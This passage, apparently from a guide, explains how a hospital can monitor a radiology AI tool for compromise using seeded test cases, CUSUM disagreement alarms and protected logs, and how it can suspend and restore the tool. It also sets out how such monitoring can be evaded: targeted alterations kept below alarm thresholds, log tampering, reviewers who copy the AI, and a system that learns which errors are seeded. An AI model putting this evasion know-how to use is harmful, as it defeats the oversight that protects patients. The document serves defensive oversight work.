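People are more likely to miss something when it is rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

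One explanation is that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner. Another is that they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Some misses are only hasty button presses, which people correct if they get the chance. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that letting people correct their responses doesn't remove the effect when the search is difficult.

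Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of cancers under clinic conditions, but 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half the patients had cancer. The effect can be much larger for very rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

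An attacker's changes are likely to be rare. The 50 altered scans in the earlier example were 0.5% of the hospital's total, or half as common as the tools that people missed 30% of the time.

### Whether inserted cases improve detection

Seeded cases make errors more common, so they might improve detection as well as measure it. The evidence for this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and others tried. Only one made people find more rare targets, and it also raised false alarms. According to Chen and Howe, people given this remedy searched 1,000 images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target. The researchers interrupted the search with ten blocks of 40 images, and half the images in these blocks contained a target. During these blocks, they told people whether they had been right.

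Two later studies, one of baggage screeners and one of cytologists (who examine cells for signs of cancer), found that such bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless images. But the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen cases. Chen and Howe tried to make it last by inserting targets throughout a simulated breast screening task, so that 44% of images contained a target. They compared this with the Australian practice of having two people read each image. In their more realistic experiment, the inserted targets raised both detection and false alarms, but did not convincingly improve people's ability to tell targets from harmless images. They advised against a clinical trial.

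Extra false alarms can easily cancel the benefit of seeding. If seeding raised the hospital's catch rate from 40% to 50%, its radiologists would catch 50 more of the 95% accurate tool's errors per 10,000 scans. But a rise of only half a percentage point in their false override rate would lead them to wrongly override about 48 more correct drafts. Seeding could still be worthwhile if most of the extra errors caught were missed bleeds.

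The most recent experiments are more encouraging about false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to find rare letters among similar ones, and added extra displays with known targets throughout the task. In the last of four experiments, detection of the real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, and false alarms stayed below 2%. Students who were told the right answer after each extra display did better overall. But when students searched for two different letters and the extra displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other.

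That limit matters more under attack than in ordinary work. If the hospital seeded only large bleeds, its radiologists might get better at finding those but not the subtle ones an attacker would choose. Letters are much simpler than brain scans, so varied examples of bleeding might have a wider effect. Becker and colleagues mention research in which airports with threat image projection detected more threats than airports without it, but the system's performance data are classified.

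The main reason to seed cases in a hospital is therefore measurement. Seeding enough cases to change how radiologists search, as these experiments did, would take up much of the time a department needs for patients.

### Running seeded cases safely

The hospital must withdraw a seeded case before anyone acts on it. In April 2006, a screener at Atlanta's airport saw what looked like an explosive on her X-ray machine. AviationPros reports that she pressed a button that should have identified the image as a test, but it failed to respond. Officials closed the security checkpoints for two hours, and staff searched the bags by hand and found nothing. Schneier (2006), in *Software Failure Causes Airport Evacuation*, explains that the software normally flashes "This is a test" on the screen after a short delay. The Los Angeles Times' *LAX Terminals Cleared; Security Test Blamed* reports that officials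 partly evacuated two terminals after a screener mistook a test image for a real gun.

In the hospital, the software should stop the report as soon as the radiologist signs it and tell her the case was a test. A duty manager should also keep a list of seeded cases on a separate system, so that a failed message doesn't send doctors looking for a patient who doesn't exist. The AI system should have no access to that list, because an attacker who read it would learn which kinds of error the hospital checks for.

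Seeded cases also have to vary and look real. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners judged that 34% of inserted images had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for images with a threat among loose items in a tray and 8% for those with a threat inside a bag. Screeners may learn to spot the fakes instead of the weapons, in which case a detection rate of 88% would overstate how many real weapons they would find. A hospital that reused the same few scans, or took them all from an older scanner, would have the same problem.

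Managers should not punish anyone for a single miss. A radiologist who catches 80% of wrong recommendations has an 89% chance of missing at least one of ten seeded cases (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The EU airport rule avoids this problem because it depends on a screener's overall rate and leads to training.

Small samples make even an overall rate imprecise. Suppose radiologists catch 30 of 50 seeded errors. The estimated catch rate *p* is 60%, and the usual approximate 95% interval for *n* cases is:

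p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives a range from about 46% to 74%, so the hospital can't tell whether its radiologists catch fewer than half of the errors or nearly three-quarters. It would need 200 cases to halve this range. A radiologist who saw one seeded case a week would take about a year to reach 50, and by then her catch rate might have changed.

Pooling several radiologists' results gives an answer sooner but can hide a type of case they often miss. If ten of the 50 seeded cases were subtle bleeds and the radiologists caught one, the catch rate for subtle bleeds could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The hospital should seed more of the cases it most fears missing, even if this lowers the overall catch rate.

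### Using disagreement as an alarm

Seeded cases test the reviewers but can't show that the AI has changed. Individual radiologists may not notice such a change either, but someone who adds up all their disagreements with the AI may see it much earlier.

A suitable method is the *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, which began in manufacturing. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of it to monitor complications after surgery. This version keeps a running score that rises with each bad outcome and falls with each good one, and it signals a problem when the score crosses a limit.

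Suppose that radiologists' final decisions normally differ from the tool's recommendation in 5% of cases, and the hospital wants to know if this rises to 10%. Each case changes the score by the natural logarithm of how much likelier that result is at 10% than at 5%:

- A disagreement is twice as likely at 10%, so it adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693.
- An agreement is slightly less likely at 10%, so it subtracts 0.054, because ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054.

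The score never falls below zero. Otherwise, eleven good months would build up a large negative score, and the tool could then perform badly for a long time before the score climbed back to zero. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100. At that point, the results since the score was last zero are about 100 times as likely at a rate of 10% as at 5%.

About 13 agreements cancel one disagreement. At the normal rate there are 19 agreements for each disagreement, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At a 10% disagreement rate there are only nine, and the score rises by an average of 0.021 per case (0.1 × 0.693 − 0.9 × 0.054). Dividing 4.6 by 0.021 gives an average of about 220 cases before the alarm. The true average is a little lower because the score can't fall below zero.

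One reviewer who handles 50 cases a day would need more than four days to reach 220 cases. Twenty such reviewers together handle 1,000 a day, so their pooled score would set off the alarm within a few hours.

Pooling also makes false alarms more frequent. At the normal 5% rate, a limit of 4.6 gives roughly one false alarm in 7,000 cases, which is about seven months of work for one reviewer but only seven days for twenty. Raising the limit to 6.9 would reduce false alarms to roughly one in 75,000 cases, or one every 15 working weeks for the twenty reviewers. The alarm would then take about 330 cases to detect the rise, which is still less than a day's work for the twenty, so a large team can use the higher limit.

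In the running example, radiologists override 4.85% of drafts from the 95% accurate tool. If their catch and false override rates stayed the same, overrides would reach 10% when the tool's accuracy fell to about 81%. The hospital could detect that fall sooner by comparing the tool with the radiologists' first answers, recorded before they see the draft. Those answers would disagree with the tool in about 16% of cases before the fall and 26% after it. With the weights recalculated for those rates, the alarm would take about 125 cases to go off.

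An alarm shows that something has changed, but the cause may be harmless. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides rose sharply in April 2023 for an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. Al Wahsh and colleagues report that technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. Interviews revealed that the clinic had just ended universal masking, so staff practice had changed while the alert had not. Staff overrode the three alerts whose overrides rose sharply about 95% of the time, the same rate as for the eight stable high-volume alerts, so only the trend pointed to a new problem.

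### When the alarm stays silent

The alarm depends on reviewers disagreeing with the AI when it is wrong. If they copy its answers, a corrupted tool produces no extra disagreements. A second score can check for this by testing whether disagreement has fallen from 5% to 2.5%. It would need about 575 cases to detect that fall, or about 180 if reviewers stopped disagreeing altogether. A fall could also mean the tool has improved. Seeded cases can separate the two explanations, because reviewers who have stopped checking will miss the errors in those too.

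The radiologist's first answers don't help reveal an attack if the radiologist and the tool receive the same false scan, because the two will agree. Detecting that kind of attack requires comparing the scans they received with the scanner's originals.

The alarm may also fail to sound if the attacker alters few cases. With these weights, the score tends to rise only when disagreement exceeds about 7.2%, and targeted errors may barely change the overall rate. The hospital can keep separate scores for important groups, such as scans that the tool rates as clear in patients with a recent head injury. Fifty altered scans would be hard to notice among 10,000 but could stand out in a group of 500, if the radiologists catch some of them. Each extra score adds false alarms, so the hospital should choose the groups by how much harm an error would do.

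Finally, someone who can change the log can remove the disagreements. The same person could add false ones to discredit a sound tool.

### What to record and who should watch

The record has to let an investigator reconstruct what the reviewer knew and decided. Five entries do most of this work.

| Entry | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The reviewer's first judgement | Whether reviewers can still do the task themselves, and how often the AI changes their minds |
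| The recommendation as displayed, with the time and the AI's version | Whether the screen matched the model's output, and whether trouble began with an update |
| The evidence the reviewer saw, and where it came from | Whether the suspicious cases share a data source |
| The final decision | Whether the reviewer overrode the AI, and whether a later system changed the decision |
| The reason for any disagreement | What reviewers noticed before anyone suspected an attack |

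The reason for an override is the hardest entry to collect honestly. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, found that staff selected no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they overrode. Another 43.3% carried the stock reason "physician approved override". Staff rarely typed their own reason, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". A hospital will probably learn more if it offers a few specific choices and visibly follows up on the answers.

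The record also needs protection from the people and systems it covers. The AI system should be able to add entries but never change or delete them, and the hospital should keep a copy under separate passwords. Each night, software could calculate a hash, a short code based on the day's entries, and send it to someone outside the department. If anyone later altered an entry, the entries would no longer match the hash. The hash can't reveal entries that were false from the start or never arrived, so the hospital should also compare the number of logged cases with the scanner's own count.

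In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override with its reasons and report test results to senior management. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. It also warns that reviewers can introduce errors themselves, and recommends a process for overturning the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer".

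The person who watches the record should therefore work outside the reviewing team. A radiology manager with a daily reporting target has a reason to welcome a low override rate, and the tool's supplier has a reason to blame the radiologists. A patient safety officer, working with the hospital's security staff, has less at stake. The officer should see each reviewer's scores as well as the pooled score. If one radiologist's disagreements double, she may be tired or someone may be using her account, but if everyone's double on the same morning, the officer should check the tool and its data first.

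## Suspending the system and working without it

When an alarm shows that radiologists are disagreeing with the tool more often, the patient safety officer has to act before anyone knows the cause. An investigation may take days, and 180 new scans arrive every day. The officer can leave the tool running, restrict it or suspend it, and any of these choices could harm patients if the officer misjudges the cause.

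### When to suspend the tool

Let *q* be the probability that someone has compromised the tool. Let *h* be the error rate of radiologists working alone, *n* their error rate with a sound tool, and *k* their error rate with a compromised one. If the hospital keeps the tool, it should expect an error rate of (1 − q)n + qk. If it suspends the tool, it should expect h. Suspension therefore reduces errors when (1 − q)n + qk is greater than h, which rearranges to:

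q > (h − n) / (k − n)

In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, the tool's accuracy fell from 95% to 70%, and h was 12%, n was 5.85% and k was 20.1%. The threshold is therefore 6.15/14.25, or 43%. If the officer thinks there is a 20% chance of compromise, the expected number of errors in a day's 180 scans is about 16 with the tool and 22 without it, so the hospital should keep using the tool while it investigates.

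That answer treats all errors as equally harmful and assumes that manual work causes no harmful delay. But an attacker will probably choose damaging errors, so let *w* be the harm from each extra error the compromise causes, relative to an ordinary one. Manual work may also keep urgent patients waiting, so let *d* be the harm from delay, expressed as a number of ordinary errors per scan. The rule becomes:

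q > (h + d − n) / (w(k − n))

| Assumption | Suspend if the chance of compromise exceeds |
|---|---|
| All errors are equally harmful and manual work causes no delay | 43% |
| The attacker's errors are three times as harmful | 14% |
| Delay does as much harm as three errors per 100 scans | 64% |
| Both | 21% |

If delay did more harm than about eight errors per 100 scans and the attacker's errors were no worse than ordinary ones, the hospital should keep using the tool even if it were certain the tool was compromised.

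A well-hidden attack has a similar result. The attacker who corrupted 50 recommendations in 10,000 raised the error rate so little that suspending the tool would be worthwhile only if the attacker's errors were more than 14 times as harmful as ordinary ones. A missed bleed might be that much more harmful than a false alarm, but the hospital has a better option if it knows what the attacker is doing. If the attack hides bleeding, for example, radiologists could keep using the tool's warnings but disregard its "clear" ratings and read those scans themselves. This would not protect patients if the attacker had altered the archived scans.

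The officer also needs an estimate of q, and an alarm alone rarely makes it high. At 180 scans a day, the stricter alarm from the previous section would go off by mistake about once every 14 months. If the hospital expects one compromise every ten years, only about one alarm in ten will be real. Suppose a technician then finds an unexplained difference between an archived scan and the scanner's original, and that such a difference is ten times as likely if the tool has been compromised as if it hasn't. The chance of compromise rises from about 10% to 53%, which is enough to suspend the tool under the basic rule. These inputs are guesses, but they are easier to settle and write down before an incident than during one.

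An attacker might also stage obvious failures to provoke a suspension, so the officer should reconsider any suspension at a regular time, such as every morning, in light of new evidence.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that operators set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and leaves the choice of thresholds to them. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this voluntary guidance with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries. It covers operational technology, the computers that monitor and control physical equipment such as dams and water treatment works.

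CISA also wants operators to be able to suspend an AI system. They should negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features, and their safety and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Any process that uses AI should be able to go back to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies are most cautious about AI that controls equipment directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. They recommend limiting such control unless a person is involved, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

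### Whether people can still do the work

The suspension rule assumes that radiologists working alone still misread only 12% of scans. That figure may have been accurate before the hospital bought the tool, but it could be out of date now that the radiologists have spent eleven months reading scans with a draft attached.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate most of a job and leave the operator with the tasks they couldn't automate, along with the tiring work of monitoring the machine. The operator no longer practises the main skills in daily work, but still needs them for rare and crucial interventions. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the amount of training operators need.

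Lost skill would also change when the hospital should suspend the tool. If the radiologists' own error rate had increased from 12% to 15%, the threshold would rise from 43% to 64%, and the hospital would have to keep using a tool that was probably compromised because its staff were no longer good enough to replace it. Lost skill could also make radiologists worse at catching a compromised tool's errors, which would bring the threshold back down.

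The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can highlight possible growths on the video. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists performed the 1,443 procedures. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period.

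The drop is large enough to matter to patients (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points), and it remained after statistical adjustment. But the study was observational, so it can't prove that using AI eroded anyone's skill. According to the review, a different mix of patients, a seasonal change or an existing trend could also explain the drop. The review found no other study with direct evidence on the question.

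A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their access to AI, and measured how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the six experienced endoscopists, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced ones, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Adjusted for differences between patients, the less experienced group's rate was no higher or lower after AI than before.

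This result is reassuring but does not rule out skill loss. For the experienced endoscopists, the margin of error allows a fall from about 28% to 23%, which is close to the Polish result. The trial had no comparison group, and some of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. Most endoscopists had used AI for only about 100 procedures, so the trial shows little about the effects of years of use.

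AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved trainees' later colonoscopies, but the study included only six endoscopists.

Because the evidence is so mixed, the hospital should measure its own radiologists. If they record an answer before seeing the tool's draft, the hospital can use those answers to keep a running estimate of h. But the answers come from days when everything else works normally, so the hospital should also run a drill in which the department works without the tool for a whole day. The drill would show how long patients wait and whether urgent scans still reach a radiologist quickly.

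CISA recommends that industrial staff keep their manual skills and learn to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as temperature and voltage readings or what they see and hear themselves.

### Manual work after two cyberattacks

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees, and Ireland's public health service both had to work manually after ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. Neither attack corrupted an AI system. Ransomware is also obvious to its victims, so these cases show how people cope without their computers but not whether they would notice false advice from an AI.

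At Hydro in March 2019, production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants while others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). Energy and alumina production ran as normal, and the smelters kept going with more manual work. Extruded Solutions, which makes shaped aluminium products, was the worst-hit division because several of its plants could not connect to their production systems.

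Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 22* put the Extruded Solutions division at about half its normal capacity. *Update on cyber attack March 27* reported that the division's output had recovered to 70–80%, but that its Building Systems units were still at about 20%. In *Update on cyber attack March 26*, Hydro estimated that the first full week had cost it 300–350 million Norwegian kroner, mostly from lost sales and margins in Extruded Solutions.

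BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes the manual work at one plant. Customers sent orders by text or to employees' personal email accounts. Staff printed the orders on old computers from storage, and salespeople put on safety gear and carried the paper to the factory floor. Workers there still knew how to make the products but had to be told which ones to make.

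Production recovered faster than the office systems. According to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12*, production at Extruded Solutions was back to 85–90% more than three weeks after the attack, though with many workarounds. Billing was behind, the company had postponed its quarterly results, and its chief information officer said full recovery would take time. In *Ransomware taught key lessons*, an interview by Norway's safety regulator, Havtil, Hydro staff recommend keeping essential information on paper. According to the article, keeping the company's office network separate from its factories helped sustain production.

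Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) had a harder time. After criminals encrypted many of its systems on 14 May 2021, it shut down its whole network to contain the attack, including systems the criminals had not reached. *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review the HSE commissioned from the accountancy firm PwC, reports that clinicians immediately lost access to patient records, laboratory systems, email and networked phones. The table combines the review's findings with those in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General.

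| Work | What staff could still do | What they could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Patient records | Write notes on paper and give patients temporary record numbers | See existing electronic records, or rely on automatic prompts for missing information |
| Imaging | Take and view new X-rays within the hospital | See earlier images or share new ones with other hospitals |
| Radiotherapy | Arrange urgent treatment at private hospitals | Treat patients at five public centres in the days after the attack |
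| Communication | Use mobile phones, analogue lines, fax and meetings | Use email or networked phones |

The HSE needed 130 days to decrypt all its servers and restore 99% of its applications. It would probably have taken much longer if the attackers had not released the decryption key after six days. A month after the attack, the HSE had restored only about half of its applications. It had no plan for a complete loss of its computers and no list of which clinical systems to restore first. It spent about €51 million responding to the attack in 2021, not counting the staff time needed to keep paper records and enter them into the computers later.

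PwC found that services that still relied on paper records were arguably the best equipped to cope. Paper has its own drawbacks on ordinary days, so this doesn't mean hospitals should go back to it. At both Hydro and the HSE, people worked best where the information they needed existed outside the failed network. Even a skilled radiologist may misjudge a scan if she can't compare it with last year's, so a hospital's fallback procedure should give her a separate copy of recent scans and patient histories.

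The HSE also gave doctors, nurses and midwives clinical indemnity, but only a week after the attack. A hospital should arrange indemnity beforehand, because staff who fear blame for mistakes made without their usual records may hesitate to stop using a suspect tool.

Hydro reported its output, and the Irish reviews describe delays and missing information, but none of these accounts gives the number or rate of wrong decisions during manual work. They show that people can keep essential work going for weeks, but not whether they do it as accurately as before.

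### Finding and reopening affected decisions

Suspending the tool protects future patients but not those already sent home with a false "clear". The hospital has to work out when the compromise began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. In the Irish attack, the criminals got into the first computer on 18 March, 57 days before the encryption. At 180 scans a day, the hospital would process about 10,260 scans in that time. It should start from the earliest date the attacker could have changed anything, and narrow the period only when it has evidence.

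Rereading all those scans at five minutes each would take 855 hours. The three radiologists can read for a combined 18 hours a day, so they would need more than 47 days, with no time for new patients. The quickest way to shorten the list depends on where the compromise occurred:

- If the attacker altered the archived scans, software can compare them with the scanner's originals. With 50 real alterations and harmless differences in one scan in 100, about 150 scans would need rereading, which is less than a day's work for the department.
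- If the attacker altered the model, the hospital can run a clean version on the same scans and reread those on which the two versions disagree.
- If the attacker altered the display, the record of what each radiologist saw will differ from the model's stored output.
- If the attacker blocked overrides, the radiologists' corrections will be missing from the patients' records.

Each method depends on a record the attacker could not change. If the scanner has already deleted its originals, the hospital may have to call patients back for another scan.

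The hospital should start its review with patients it can still help, such as those with a recent head injury whom the tool rated clear. Radiologists should reread the original scans without seeing the first reports. They should also review cases in which a colleague overrode the tool, since false answers on the display could have led to bad overrides as well as bad approvals.

Checking a sample of scans isn't enough to close the investigation safely. If 50 scans in 10,000 are false, a random sample of 300 has a 22% chance of containing none of them. Even when the sample includes one, a radiologist may miss a subtle bleed.

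Other organisations can reopen decisions in a similar way, though they can't always reverse them. A benefits agency can reconsider a refusal and pay what it owes, while a bank may find that the money from a fraudulent payment has already left the receiving account. People whose cases were wrongly decided in their favour are unlikely to complain, so the organisation has to look for those cases itself.

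Decisions made during the suspension need checking too. HSE staff had to match temporary record numbers to existing patients and enter weeks of paper notes into the computers. The Comptroller and Auditor General reports that some data could not be recovered and that its loss would affect clinical practice for some time. The hospital should mark every report written without the tool or without earlier scans, so that a radiologist can review it once the missing information is available.

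### Bringing the tool back in stages

Irish hospitals reconnected in three stages if investigators had found signs of the attackers in their systems. They first used internal systems without the internet, then had limited internet access, and then returned to normal use. Investigators had to check each hospital's systems for remaining signs of the attack before the hospital could rejoin the network. Hydro checked every PC and server and rebuilt the encrypted ones from backups.

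An AI tool needs more than a check for malicious software, because a computer without any can still run an altered model. A recent backup may contain the same alteration, so the hospital needs a copy from before the break-in. CISA calls for a "known good state" that operators can restore, and for testing an AI system away from live equipment before it goes into use.

| Stage | What the tool does | What the hospital should establish before moving on |
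|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | Reads old scans with confirmed answers, away from patient systems | Technicians have closed the attacker's way in, the model matches a trusted copy, and the tool finds the kinds of bleed the attack hid |
| Silent running | Reads new scans, but nobody sees its answers | It disagrees with radiologists about as often as it did before the attack, and archived scans match the originals |
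| Second opinion | Shows its answer only after the radiologist has recorded hers, and does not reorder the queue | Radiologists catch seeded errors, their corrections last, and they can still switch the tool off |
| Normal use | Drafts reports and reorders the queue | Monitoring, seeded cases and manual drills continue |

Silent running gives useful evidence quickly, because the hospital would collect 500 scans in about three days. A tool that is 95% accurate should disagree with the radiologists' unaided answers on about 16% of them, give or take three percentage points, while one that is 70% accurate would disagree on about 35%. A sample of this size is enough to detect a serious decline in accuracy, but not an attack on 50 scans in 10,000. The hospital has to rely on the trusted copy of the model and the comparison with original scans to rule out an attack that small.

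If the tool is sound, each extra day without it means about 11 more errors in 180 scans. But if the tool is compromised, the hospital would repeat the harm by bringing it back and might have to reopen another set of decisions. The hospital could therefore limit the silent test to a few days and require firm evidence about the model and its data before radiologists see any answers.

The hospital should then tell its radiologists what the attacker changed, how technicians fixed it and how the tool performed in the tests. Otherwise, some radiologists may keep rejecting the tool's correct recommendations, which could cancel the benefit of restoring it.
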